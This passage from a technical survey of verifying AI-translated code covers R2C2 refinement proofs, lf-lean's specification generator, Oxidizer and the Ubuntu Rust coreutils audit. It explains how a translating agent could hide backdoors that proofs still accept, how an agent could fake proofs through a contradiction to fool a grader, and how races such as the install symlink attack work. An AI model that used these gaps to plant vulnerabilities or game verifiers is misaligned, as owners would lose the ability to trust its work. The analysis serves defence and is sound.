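The first column understates R2C2's advantage, because the other two tools validate only a limited set of inputs and loop iterations. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved, and none was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT supplied impossible inputs, such as a length that did not match the array. In 32, it required identical results where refinement allows a difference, such as when the C had undefined behaviour. In the other 23, it altered the program while preparing it, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones. RustAssure reported differences for 68 proved translations, sometimes because it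 paired the arguments wrongly or ran out of time and compared incomplete formulas. Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three real errors.

Part of R2C2's lead may come from human help, since Kim and colleagues worked out the input restrictions for each program by hand.

### What a proof costs

A validation took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, or about 22 cents per line of C. The medians were lower, at 13 minutes and $1.09. The most expensive program, which has three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.31. Finding a counterexample took 6.6 minutes on average.

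Kim and colleagues also gave four models the same 21 programs, seven at each of three levels of difficulty. They defined the levels by how long GPT-6.1 Sol had needed before. The table gives the average time and cost per program:

| Model | Proved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20 | 11 min, $0.65 | 85 min, $12.67 | 201 min, $40.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21 | 8 min, $0.57 | 42 min, $5.73 | 193 min, $27.29 |
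| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 9 min, $3.86 | 46 min, $27.80 | 150 min, $155.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 min, $2.87 | 53 min, $27.64 | 137 min, $60.78 |

Terra has the lowest price per token, but its total cost was never the lowest, and it did not complete one hard program within the six-hour limit. The stronger models saved time only on the hard programs. For a given model, a hard program cost about 20 to 60 times as much as an easy one, so the average cost per line is a poor guide to the cost of a whole codebase.

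The largest test was the 312-line C reference implementation of QOI, an image format. R2C2 proved the translations of its reading and writing functions in 12.6 and 7.0 hours, respectively. The total comes to nearly four minutes per line, about twice the average for the short programs.

These functions use files, so the proof also has to match their file operations. R2C2 records opening, reading and closing a file as events with the same names in both languages. If the C reads a file in several pieces and the Rust reads it all at once, the events differ and the proof fails, even though a user would notice no difference. The models also leave out C's file buffering. Kim and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and do not claim full support for input and output.

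### Where the theorem permits a backdoor

As the password program showed, refinement allows a backdoor on inputs that trigger undefined behaviour in the C source. Juglaret, Hriţcu and colleagues (2016) note in *Beyond Good and Evil* that a valid C compiler may generate code that, on such inputs, does "anything a remote attacker may want". R2C2's theorem allows a translator to do the same.

`has_duplicate` shows how someone could exploit this. Its C version keeps the copied list on the stack, an area of memory that Linux usually limits to 8 megabytes, or about two million integers. R2C2's model has a limit too, and a C run that exceeds it has undefined behaviour. Suppose a bank uses the function to reject batches in which a payment number occurs twice, and the Rust translation returns false for every list above the limit. For such a list *vs*, the Rust program has a single trace:

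input *vs*, return false

The C program has every trace that begins with the input *vs*, including this one. So the translation refines the source, and an agent could prove this without breaking any rule. An attacker could then collect a payment twice by hiding the repeated number in a large enough batch, whereas the original C program would probably have crashed on that batch.

Abate and colleagues work out what an owner has to prove to rule this out. In their account of CompCert's guarantee, a target trace *t* is acceptable if the source has a trace *s* such that

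*s* = *t*, or *s* = *m* · wrong and *t* begins with *m*

Here *m* is the list of events before the undefined operation, and "wrong" marks the operation itself. The target must still reproduce *m*, so an undefined operation late in a run does not permit earlier differences.

Suppose the owner wants to be sure that the target never performs some event *e*, such as deleting a file. If a target trace contains *e*, the matching source trace either contains *e* or ends in "wrong". The owner therefore has to prove that the source never performs *e* and has no undefined behaviour.

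The second statement is false for a C program with a memory-safety vulnerability, so the owner has to repair the program first. The bank could change the C function to return true for lists of more than a million numbers, so that it rejects those batches. If a million numbers fit on the stack, the function would then have defined behaviour on every list. A translation that returns false for a longer list would no longer be a refinement, and R2C2 needs no changes to check this.

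The owner can repair only known flaws, however. Trying to prove that the C has no undefined behaviour would reveal others, but that can be a large project of its own. An alternative is to put an extra requirement on the Rust program. If *U* is the set of inputs on which the source may have undefined behaviour, the requirement is

Beh(target on *x*) ⊆ Refusals, for every *x* in *U*

"Refusals" contains only traces in which the program stops or returns an agreed error, without making another external call. Ordinary refinement covers the remaining inputs. *U* is difficult to choose. If it is too small, part of the gap remains, and if it is too large, the program must refuse legitimate inputs.

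The gap is less serious for honest mistakes. Safe Rust stops the program when it accesses an array out of bounds, so the translation will often fail in a controlled way where the C would have corrupted memory. An owner who suspects the translator of tampering cannot count on this.

Some code may also stay in C during a gradual migration. *SECOMP* (2024) extends CompCert to protect such programs by dividing them into compartments. If undefined behaviour lets an attacker take over one compartment, the attacker can reach the others only through their permitted interfaces.

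Undefined operations can also let a translation leak secrets. In LLVM IR, some of them, such as a signed addition that overflows, produce a result called *poison*. The program continues, and full undefined behaviour begins only if it needs the actual value, for instance to choose a branch. When a C function returns poison, R2C2 accepts any value of the right type from the Rust function. Suppose a C function takes a counter and a secret number and returns the counter plus one. When the counter is at its maximum, the Rust version can return the secret and still refine the source.

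This is the same kind of leak as the server's secret bit. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) calls the general problem the "refinement paradox". *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) avoids it by forbidding free choices in the source if an observer could see their outcome. With R2C2, the owner would have to show that the C function never returns poison.

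### Inputs and effects outside the theorem

Users of R2C2 can restrict each argument, for example to positive numbers, non-empty lists or lowercase text. The drivers ignore all other inputs. If the user restricts a login function to lowercase names, the translation could contain a backdoor that opens for any name with a capital letter.

R2C2 also treats all text as ASCII, so it would not detect the crashes on invalid Unicode that Hassnain found. The owner can close both gaps at run time by adding a few lines of Rust that check the restrictions before each call and reject any input that violates them.

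The guarantee also assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust. Compiled programs sometimes contain `undef`, LLVM's marker for a value the program never set. R2C2's description of LLVM IR does not cover `undef`, so the tool replaces it with poison in the C program and with zero or a null pointer in the Rust program. Both replacements make the theorem easier to prove. They are harmless in safe Rust, which never reads a value before setting it. Unsafe Rust can read unset values, and R2C2 might then prove that a function returns zero when the real program returns whatever was last in that memory, such as part of a password.

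Kim and colleagues asked the translating model for safe Rust, but a model may still produce unsafe code. The owner can add the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks in that package.

R2C2's traces leave out side channels, so a translation can leak a key through timing and still have a valid proof.

The compiled programs in the proof also differ from the ones an owner would normally release. Kim and colleagues use a low optimisation level and switch off several optimisations. They also make every Rust panic, a type of runtime error, end the whole process, whereas a server built with ordinary settings can often survive a panic and lose only one request. An owner who releases a build with different settings relies on the compilers to preserve the properties checked in Rocq.

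Each driver calls its function only once, in fresh memory. A translation that counted its calls in a global variable and misbehaved from the thousandth call could therefore satisfy the theorem, provided that R2C2 supports the instructions the translation uses. Kim and colleagues limit the tool to programs with one public function and suggest validating larger programs one pair of functions at a time. This approach would not reveal a difference that depends on earlier calls, so the owner of a library that keeps data between calls would need a theorem about sequences of calls.

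## lf-lean: one specification for a whole migration

For every function that R2C2 validates, a person has to choose the allowed inputs and should review how the agent paired the arguments. That is manageable for 519 short programs. But the Bun port produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, which would be about 100 functions a minute if they were as short as R2C2's test programs. If each function took one minute to review, keeping up with that peak rate would require about 100 people working continuously.

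Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, proposes writing one program that generates all the specifications. People review this generator once, however many specifications it produces. The approach suits translation because every translated program must meet the same requirement, which is to do what its source does. Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026) tests the idea on *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning about programs. AI agents translated the book's code from Rocq to Lean.

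The project covered 1,276 statements, about 6,000 lines of Rocq. More than 90% of the statements use earlier ones, and the most any statement uses is 61. Theorem left out the book's proofs, because replacing one proof of a theorem with another does not change how the rest of the code behaves.

### How the generator works

Each statement goes through five steps:

1. The generator, rocq-dove, reads the Rocq code and writes a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
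2. An agent writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing tool converts the compiled Lean code back to Rocq, because the theorem compares two pieces of Rocq code.
4. The agent writes a Rocq proof that the original and the converted translation correspond.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. If the check fails, the agent tries again.

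The grader also checks for a less obvious trick, in which an agent introduces a contradiction. Some Rocq code leaves a type undefined and only lists its properties, as mathematicians often do with the real numbers. An agent could define the real numbers as an empty set while keeping the assumption that they include at least one number, and then use this contradiction to prove any translation correct.

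The theorem needs a suitable definition of "correspond". Strict equality is too strong, since Rocq treats two data types as different even if their definitions have the same text. For a type *A* and its translation *A′*, the theorem instead requires two conversion functions, *to* and *from*, that undo each other. A value *a* corresponds to *a′* if *to*(*a*) = *a′*. A function *f* corresponds to *f′* if

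*to*(*f*(*a*)) = *f′*(*to*(*a*)) for every *a*

If *f* returns the next working day, for example, a translation that returns Saturday for Friday fails this equation.

The same definition does not work for theorem statements. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so a reversible conversion exists between any two true statements. "My compiler is correct" would correspond to "1 = 1" if both were true. The generator therefore compares statements part by part. A statement *F*(*A*, *B*) needs a translation *F′*(*A′*, *B′*) in which *A* corresponds to *A′* and *B* to *B′*. *F* and *F′* must also give corresponding results for all other corresponding arguments. The statement "1 = 1" must then become an equation between the translated 1 and itself.

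With the simpler definition, the generator would have accepted a worthless translation of every true theorem in the book. A mistake in a generator can affect every function, while a mistake in a handwritten specification usually affects only one, so the single review has to be very careful.

### Results and the reported speed-up

The agents translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. People solved six difficult statements by hand in about 15 hours, which allowed the agents to complete the remaining 33.

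The agents translated one statement at a time and relied on the finished translations of earlier ones. When a model tried to translate a statement together with all its dependencies, it never succeeded with more than nine. Longer statements were also harder. Theorem rated 93% of the shortest statements as easy, but only half of those with 14 to 16 lines and none with 20 or more. Many C functions are longer than 20 lines.

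The reported speed-up of 350 times compares the 15 hours with an estimate of what the work would have taken without AI:

- Proofs: in a survey of large verification projects, the median was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, 6,000 lines take about 2.3 person-years, which Theorem gives as 2.5.
- Translation: the result has about 25,000 lines of Lean. At 100,000 lines a year, that takes three months.
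- Ratio: the total of 2.75 person-years is about 5,500 working hours, or roughly 370 times 15 hours.

Theorem attributes the 2.5 person-years to the 215,000 lines of proof, but at the surveyed rate those lines would take 84 years. The 2.5 person-year estimate holds only for the source lines.

The ratio also overstates the AI's advantage. The surveyed projects include an operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, which are probably harder to verify, line for line, than textbook examples. The 15 hours exclude the time spent building the generator, the grader and the software that runs the agents. If that took one person-year, the speed-up for this book alone would be less than threefold. A large speed-up therefore depends on reusing the generator on other Rocq code.

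The generator saves work that *Minif2f in Rocq*, by Viennot, Baudart and colleagues, left to human reviewers. In that project, language models translated 478 mathematical theorems to Rocq. Experts reviewed 150 of the translations and found three errors. At the same rate, the 328 they did not review would contain six or seven more.

The generated theorems made the Lean code less readable. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (2026) calls the code "non-idiomatic", and it is about four times as long as the original. Theorem suspects that the agents wrote awkward code partly because it was easier to match with the Rocq. A similar incentive in a C migration could produce Rust that imitates C, which is hard to maintain and more likely to need unsafe blocks.

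### Why C and Rust are harder

A Rocq function always finishes, and its result depends only on its arguments, so the equation for *f* and *f′* covers everything the function does. A C function can also change memory through a pointer, read a global variable, write to a file or run forever, and a general specification has to account for all of this.

R2C2 is already a specification generator for a small part of C and Rust. Kim and colleagues assemble each theorem from prepared components, one for each supported kind of data. So, apart from the input restrictions, most of the human work grows with the variety of data types and library functions, not the number of lines of code.

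Changed interfaces add special cases. In the QOI image library, the C function that reads a file returns a pointer to the pixels, while the Rust version returns an optional list. The compiled Rust function writes the list to an address it receives as an extra argument instead of returning it, and R2C2's generator contains code to recognise this pattern.

Shared memory causes a different problem. Two C pointers may refer to the same array, but Rust forbids this for mutable references. A general theorem would have to specify which pointers may overlap, and C function declarations usually do not contain this information.

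Even reversible conversions can be unsafe. If a conversion swaps true and false, a translation could swap them everywhere and still correspond to its source. This is harmless in a textbook, but in a library whose C callers expect 1 to mean "allowed", it would reverse every permission check. The owner therefore has to specify the conversion in advance.

### Translating and checking one function at a time

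An alternative is to test each function separately instead of proving a general theorem. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2025) describes Oxidizer, a tool from Amazon and the University of Bristol that does this when translating Go projects to Rust.

Oxidizer first runs the project's own tests and records the inputs and outputs of every function call, including changes to arguments and global variables. It then divides the project into functions, types and global variables. A language model translates each piece after the pieces it depends on. For features that models often mistranslate, such as error handling, the prompt includes a rule, and an ordinary program checks that the model followed it.

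The next check is *type compatibility*. As in the description of FLOURINE, let *M* convert source values to target values and *M′* convert them back. Oxidizer requires

*M′*(*M*(*v*)) = *v* for every recorded value *v*

In one example, the model translated a program that validates bank transactions from Go to Rust. A Go list can be `nil`, which is different from an empty list. The model first translated the list as a Rust `Vec`, which cannot be `nil`, so the check failed. Its next attempt used `Option<Vec>` to allow for `nil`. Without the check, the mistake would have appeared later, in a function that uses the list, where it would have been harder to trace.

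The check can catch only errors that the recorded values expose. Even in the corrected example, Go's `int`, which has 64 bits on most current computers, becomes a 32-bit Rust integer. The translation passes as long as no test uses a number above 2,147,483,647.

Finally, Oxidizer runs each Rust function on the recorded inputs and compares the results. It uses the original Go code for any other functions that the Rust function calls, so a wrong result must come from the function under test. When the Go function returned an error, the Rust function must also return an error, but it can be a different one. If a function still does not compile after 15 attempts, Oxidizer keeps the Go version and calls it from Rust.

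Zhang and colleagues tried this on eight projects of 314 to 9,766 lines, using Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On average, 98% of the functions compiled and 73% passed on their recorded inputs. The largest project, a geometry library with 780 functions, reached 68%. Some failures were not translation errors. In one project, the tests never ran a third of the functions, and Oxidizer counted them as failures. It also could not validate a correct function that returns a random permutation, because its output changes each time.

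Without the type checks, the average fell to 62%. When the researchers also removed the translation rules, Oxidizer got stuck on all eight projects. They expect the method to work for C with some additional analysis, for example to determine whether a pointer refers to one value or to an array.

### When correct pieces make a wrong program

Suppose a source function *f* calls *g*, and their translations are *f′* and *g′*. Write *f′*[*g*] for *f′* running with the original *g*. Checking the two functions separately means checking that

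*f′*[*g*] = *f* and *g′* = *g*

If both equations hold for every input, then *g′* can replace *g* without changing any result:

*f′*[*g′*] = *f′*[*g*] = *f*

Repeating this for each caller eventually covers the whole program. The agents in lf-lean could build on earlier translations for the same reason.

Oxidizer establishes the two equations only for recorded inputs, and then the argument can fail. Suppose a Go program's `login` function removes spaces from a name and passes it to `is_blocked`, which also removes spaces before looking the name up. The model leaves out this step in both functions. The tests include an attempt by a blocked user to log in as " mallory", with a space in front:

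| Code that runs | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go `login` with Go `is_blocked` | " mallory" | Refused |
| Rust `login` with Go `is_blocked` | " mallory" | Refused |
| Rust `is_blocked` alone | "mallory" | Blocked |
| Rust `login` with Rust `is_blocked` | " mallory" | Let in |

Both Rust functions pass. The recorded input for `is_blocked` contains no space, because the Go `login` had already removed it. Running the project's full test suite on the finished Rust program would reveal this error, but not a similar one on an input the tests don't cover. Requiring a proof for all inputs would expose the error in `is_blocked` immediately.

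Global state can break the argument even if the checks cover every input. Suppose one function counts failed passwords and another refuses further attempts after five, and the model gives each function its own copy of the counter. Both functions pass if the harness sets the right copy before each test. But in the running program, the second counter stays at zero and an attacker can keep guessing. Oxidizer records global variables to catch such errors. But global variables never changed after start-up in the eight test projects, so the results give no evidence about programs in which they do.

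Callbacks, functions that a program passes to other functions, are difficult to record. Oxidizer stores inputs as JSON, which cannot represent functions. A callback may also change data that its caller is still using, as JavaScript code did in Bun. One of R2C2's seven failures was a program with closures, functions that carry some of their surrounding data with them.

In a concurrent program, functions that are correct on their own can fail because of when they run. Suppose an account contains $100. The source holds one lock while it checks the balance and withdraws money, but the target locks the account separately for each step. Two requests for $80 can then both pass the check before either withdrawal happens. Tests that make one call at a time cannot detect this.

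Sometimes parts of the original program have no counterpart in a good translation. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. When the C code finds an error in a search pattern, it jumps out of several functions at once. It keeps the information for this jump, and for freeing memory afterwards, in a structure that the functions share. The Rust version returns the error from each function to its caller and frees the memory automatically, so it needs neither set of fields. This change affects every function that uses the structure.

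Their system, Reboot, divides the work by feature instead. It removes features from the C program one by one until, in the case of mujs, only an interpreter that can print fixed text remains. It translates this version to Rust and then restores the features one by one, testing the whole program at every stage. Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters of 6,332 to 23,271 lines, for between $463 and $1,782 each. All six passed every test that Reboot had used during the translation, but only 62% to 92% of new tests. Testing whole programs avoids having to combine separate checks, but it has the same limit as Bun's test suite.

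### The cost of proving a program as large as Bun

The strongest methods have so far handled only small programs:

| Method | Largest example | Main limit | Human work that grows with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite and AI review | Bun, 535,496 lines | Test coverage | Writing tests and reading changes to them |
| Whole-program tests by feature | Python interpreter, 23,271 lines | Test coverage | Writing tests and answering agents' questions |
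| Recorded inputs for each function | Geometry library, 9,766 lines | Test coverage | Writing tests |
| Generated specifications | *Logical Foundations*, 6,000 lines | Long statements | Solving what the agents cannot |
| Symbolic comparison | C library, 3,039 lines | Paths, loops and solver time | Judging reported differences |
| Differential fuzzing | giflib, about 3,000 lines | Rare triggers | Writing harnesses and judging differences |
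| Refinement proof | QOI, 312 lines | Proof time and unsupported features | Choosing input restrictions |

These sizes are examples and not fixed limits. Fuzzing in particular works on far larger programs, such as Chrome's JavaScript engine.

R2C2's average cost of about 22 cents per line gives a rough price for proving a program as large as Bun:

$2.91 ÷ 13.3 lines × 535,496 lines ≈ $117,000

This is less than the $165,000 that Sumner reports for the port itself. At R2C2's average speed, the proofs would take about 650 days one after another, or ten days with 64 running at once. Testing is much cheaper than proving. Schesch and Ernst paid $1.57 to $1.97 per 1,000 lines of Rust for translation and testing together, and about six times as much when they used Claude Code. At R2C2's rate, the proofs alone would cost about $220 per 1,000 lines of C.

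The $117,000 figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Bun's source is in Zig, so someone would first have to write new library models and code to relate Zig data to Rust data. R2C2 also cannot handle recursive structs or closures, and it assumes safe Rust, but about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in unsafe blocks.

Cost does not grow in proportion to length, as R2C2's hardest programs showed. The functions in a large program also depend on one another, so proving one function would require a specification for every function it calls. This could make the total cost much higher, although cheaper models could reduce it.

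The human work might be a bigger obstacle than the price. If Bun's functions were as long on average as R2C2's programs, there would be about 40,000 of them. Choosing the input restrictions at five minutes per function would take about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time. If R2C2 failed to prove 6% of the translations, as it did in the experiment, people would have to examine about 2,600 functions.

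## Ubuntu's Rust coreutils: matching outputs and new vulnerabilities

Even if someone paid for all those proofs, they would cover only the behaviour that the traces record. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has shown how much security can depend on other behaviour. In 2025 and 2026 its publisher, Canonical, replaced GNU coreutils with a Rust rewrite called uutils. GNU coreutils are C programs for basic jobs such as copying, deleting and listing files.

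uutils is mainly the work of people, not of a language model. It is still useful evidence about AI migration, because its developers tested it against the original's own test suite and a security firm then audited it. The firm found 113 problems.

### From Ubuntu 25.10 to 26.10

In March 2025, Ubuntu announced that uutils would become the default in version 25.10 and, "if the conditions are right", in 26.04, a long-term support release. The switch reached the development version of 25.10 on 4 September (Klode, 2025, *rust-coreutils transition landing in release pocket*).

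Soon after the October release, the new `date` command stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically. In the GNU version, `date -r` followed by a file name prints the time when that file last changed. The Rust version accepted the option but ignored it and printed the current time. The daily update script uses this command on a marker file to determine when it last ran, so it always got today's date and a new check never seemed due. Anyone who ran both versions on an old file would have seen the difference in output. The bug mattered for security because a machine that doesn't check for updates can miss security fixes.

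Canonical's reviewers had meanwhile found serious problems in uutils. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, they decided an internal review was not enough and hired the security firm Zellic. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive tools. According to the results quoted in *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026), this round produced 73 findings, seven of them critical and 11 high-impact. A second round, in February and March, covered the remaining tools and added 40 findings.

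Ubuntu 26.04 came out in April 2026 with most of the fixes, but it kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files. *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (unclestephen, 2026) reports that the Rust versions of these three still had eight open race conditions, a type of flaw described below. In late May, *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026) listed `df` and `true` as using GNU code too. The Rust `cp` returned on 17 August, and Canonical (2026) released Ubuntu 26.10 with the complete Rust set on 15 October.

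uutils 0.13, released in November, passes 684 of the 707 GNU tests that run, according to Linuxiac's *Rust Coreutils 0.13 Reaches 96% GNU Compatibility* (2026). While working on that version, uutils contributors sent 82 changes to the GNU project, most of them tests for cases that the GNU suite had not covered despite the original tools' decades of use.

### What the auditors found

Of the 113 problems, 44 received CVE numbers. *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by the Rust consultancy corrode, states that none of the 44 is a memory-safety error. The full list, in Funk's message *uutils coreutils CVEs* (2026), confirms this. Funk is a GNU coreutils developer and has no obvious reason to favor the rewrite. GNU coreutils, by contrast, has had several buffer overflows in recent years, including one in `pwd` that its developers fixed in 2026. So Rust seems to have prevented memory-safety errors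 here, although an audit can't show that none remain. corrode's wider claim that uutils has never shipped a memory-safety error is disputed.

The 44 descriptions can be sorted by cause, though a few would fit in more than one row:

| Cause | Number | Example | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or brief exposure | 12 | `install` overwrites a file of the attacker's choice | Another process acting during the run |
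| Options, parsing and output | 10 | `kill -1` ends every process it can | The right arguments |
| Links, special files and paths | 8 | `rm -rf ./` empties the current directory | Such files and paths |
| Permissions, owners and labels | 5 | `nohup` saves output where other users can read it | A check of each file's permissions and owner |
| Text that is not valid UTF-8 | 5 | `comm` replaces bytes in its output | Such text |
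| Lost errors | 3 | `chmod -R` reports success if only the last file worked | A failure on an earlier file |
| Order of privileged steps | 1 | `chroot` runs an attacker's code as root | A hostile library in the new root directory |

Differential testing could have exposed about 30 of these if the tester had chosen the right inputs and compared exit codes and the resulting files as well as the printed output. For example, GNU's version of `kill -1` reads −1 as a signal number and returns an error because no process number follows. The Rust version read it as a process number, which Linux interprets as every process that the user may stop. The UTF-8 faults are similar to the crashes that Hassnain found in AI translations.

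corrode concludes that matching the original exactly, bugs included, is a safety feature, and calls running the GNU test suite the right defence against such mismatches. That is sound advice for the ten faults in the second row. It does little for the 12 in the first, because a race can leave every tested output correct.

### A race in `install`

`install` copies a file to a destination and sets its permissions. Administrators often run it as root, the account that may change any file. The vulnerable part of the Rust version, CVE-2026-35355, came down to this:

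```rust
fs::remove_file(dest)?;
let mut out = File::create(dest)?;
io::copy(&mut input, &mut out)?;
```

The first line removes whatever is at the destination, and the second assumes that the place is still empty. But `dest` is only a name, and Linux looks it up again for each call. Suppose root installs a new settings file as `/srv/app/settings`, and a user called Mallory may write to the directory `/srv/app`. Mallory can plant a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another path:

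| Step | `install`, as root | Mallory | At `/srv/app/settings` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes the old file | | Nothing |
| 2 | | Creates a link to `/etc/shadow` | The link |
| 3 | Opens the path for writing | | The link |
| 4 | Copies the new settings | | The link |

In step 3, Linux follows the link to `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds the system's password hashes, then opens and empties it. Linux allows this because the request comes from root. In step 4, the settings replace the hashes. If Mallory also controls the contents of the settings file, she can choose root's new password.

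This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race, in which a program establishes a fact about a file and then relies on that fact after it may have changed. In `install`, removing the old file serves as the check. `cp` had a more literal version of the flaw. It checked that a source file was not a link and then opened the file by name. An attacker who swapped in a link between the two calls could make a privileged `cp` copy a secret file to a place the attacker could read.

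The fix makes `install` open the destination with the `create_new` option. In a single step, Linux then checks that nothing exists at the path, not even a link, and creates the file. If Mallory has put a link there, the call fails, so she can still prevent the installation but cannot redirect it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35355* (2026) lists 26.04 as unaffected, but in May it still listed 25.10 as vulnerable.

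### Why a quiet directory hides the fault

If nobody else touches the directory, the vulnerable and repaired versions leave the same file in the same place with the same permissions, whatever the file contains. The fraction *p* of inputs that exposes the fault is therefore zero, and a fuzzer that varies only the input won't find it however long it runs. The fault is triggered by someone else changing the directory. Even during an attack, `install` ends normally and reports success, and the damage is in a file that someone testing `install` would have no reason to check.

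To cover such faults, the comparison has to include what other processes do. Let *e* be another process that runs alongside program *P*, and let Beh(*P*, *e*) be the set of possible behaviours of *P* in its company, including the final contents, owners and permissions of all files. The requirement is then

Beh(target, *e*) ⊆ Beh(source, *e*) for every *e* that an attacker could run

An ordinary differential test checks this only for an *e* that does nothing.

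A tester can try other values of *e* by running an attacking process next to the program, but the timing makes this inefficient. If the gap between steps 1 and 3 lasts 20 microseconds and the swap comes at a random moment within one second, only one run in 50,000 hits it. An attacker can simply keep trying. A better test controls the timing:

1. Create a directory that an ordinary user may write to, and elsewhere a "victim" file that only root may change.
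2. Start the program as root and pause it before each system call, which is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. During one pause, act as the ordinary user and replace the destination with a link to the victim file.
4. Let the program finish, and check whether the victim file's contents, owner or permissions have changed.
5. Repeat with the swap at each of the other pauses.

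This test detects the race in `install` when a run's swap happens between the removal and the opening. It doesn't need the C program, since no correct version should change the victim file. The program must run with rights the attacker lacks, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing by redirecting it. The test must also use links, because without them the program can't be redirected to another file.

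The number of runs grows quickly when an attack requires several changes to the directory. Suppose a program makes 200 system calls and the tester considers ten possible changes at each one. Testing one change per run takes 2,000 runs, or a little over three minutes at a tenth of a second each. Testing two changes per run takes about two million runs, or more than two days. The tester can skip most pauses, because a change matters only if the program later looks up the path again. But somebody still has to think of the ten changes and repeat the process for each combination of options that runs different code.

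### Comparing system calls

Recording the system calls themselves avoids having to stage an attack. Funk did this with `mkfifo`, which creates a named pipe, a file through which two programs exchange data. He ran both versions with the option that reserves the pipe for its owner (permissions 700) and recorded their calls with `strace`, a standard Linux tool:

| | Rust version | GNU version |
|---|---|---|
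| Creates the pipe with permissions | 666: every user may read and write | 700: only the owner may |
| Then sets the permissions to | 700, following links | 700, without following links |
| Permissions at the end | 700 | 700 |

Testing only the finished pipe misses two differences that are visible in the calls. Between the Rust version's two calls, any user can open the pipe, and a program that opens it keeps its access even if the permissions change afterwards. An attacker who can write to the directory can also replace the pipe with a link, so that the second call changes another file's permissions. Funk found this fault in a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04, nine days after Canonical wrote that the vast majority of the issues were resolved.

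Recording calls takes little effort and works on any program that a tester can run. Most of the effort goes into reading the differences, because two correct versions can read a file in pieces of different sizes, load different libraries or ask for the time at different moments. The tester can filter out these differences by keeping only calls that create, change, delete or open files, set permissions or switch users, along with their options. A person who understands the calls must judge what remains. A trace also covers only one run, so like Bun's test suite, it can't reveal a missing protection in code that no test reaches.

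A simpler rule doesn't require comparison with the original program. corrode advises programmers to treat any code that acts on the same path twice as a race until they have shown otherwise. A short script could apply this rule to recorded calls, and it would flag the Rust versions of both `install` and `mkfifo`. But it would also flag GNU's `mkfifo`, which Funk considers safe. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing which code a person should read than for accepting or rejecting code.

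Some protections also depend on the platform. uutils has a module that guards against link swaps while a tool works through a directory tree, but GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Uucore package* (2026) reports that it was active only on Linux. This left macOS and FreeBSD exposed, and traces recorded on Linux would not have revealed the problem.

### A specification with an attacker in it

A proof can cover all the timings at once, but its specification has to assume that every directory the attacker can write to might change between any two system calls. Each time the program looks up a path there, it may find anything the attacker could have arranged: nothing, an ordinary file, or a link to any path on the system.

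The old `install` fails under this rule because `File::create` may open any file, including `/etc/shadow`, so nobody can prove that the program changes only its destination. `create_new` either creates a new file or returns an error. Opening a file gives the program a file descriptor, a number that refers to the file itself rather than its name. Later swaps do not affect calls that use the descriptor, so the proof can rely on those calls.

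Kim and colleagues' definition of behaviour can already cover this, because their traces include calls to the outside world and allow for every possible response. If each system call and its options counted as an event, a translation that dropped the exclusive-creation option would not refine its source. But a specification that fixes every system call would also reject many good translations, as R2C2's file events already do. A specification that records only final results would have to describe the attacker's actions explicitly.

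Either way, someone has to describe how Linux handles links, permissions, ownership and moves between disks. That description is much larger than R2C2's file models, and it becomes part of the trusted computing base. It also has to state who may write where. Verification will reject harmless code that works in root's own directories if the description lets attackers write everywhere, and it will miss the race if the description includes too few attackers. One description could at least serve all the coreutils, and probably many other programs, so the work of writing it would be shared among them, as it is with lf-lean's single generator.

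A direct requirement on the Rust code, such as "no file changes except the destination", would also catch a race inherited from the C code.

### Defences that look like clutter

The C versions of these tools contain many small precautions whose purpose is not obvious from the code. `chroot`, the source of what corrode calls the worst bug in the audit, is a good example. The command starts a program with a chosen directory as its root, and it can switch to a less privileged user first. GNU's version works in this order:

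1. It looks up the user's number.
2. It enters the new root directory.
3. It gives up root's rights and starts the program.

The Rust version of `chroot` changed the root directory before looking up the user, instead of after. With ordinary directories, the result is the same. But looking up a user can make Linux load shared libraries, and after the change those come from the new directory. An attacker who can write there can supply a library, and `chroot` runs its code while it still has root privileges. The fix moves one line so that the lookup comes first. A translator who wanted readable code might easily do the opposite and move the lookup next to the code that uses its result.

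C programmers who write system tools tend to open a directory once and then work relative to its descriptor, but the most convenient functions in Rust's standard library take a path and look it up each time. The library also has safer calls, but they are less prominent, and corrode suggests that this type of race is in some ways easier to avoid in C. A model told to write idiomatic Rust may therefore replace a safe sequence of C calls with two short, vulnerable lines. No compiler error or failed test would prompt it to restore the protection.

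The same omission would work well as a deliberately planted vulnerability, because a missing option looks like an honest simplification and the trigger depends on timing, which no search over inputs can reach. Symbolic execution would also miss it if the tool assumes that a file stays the same between calls.

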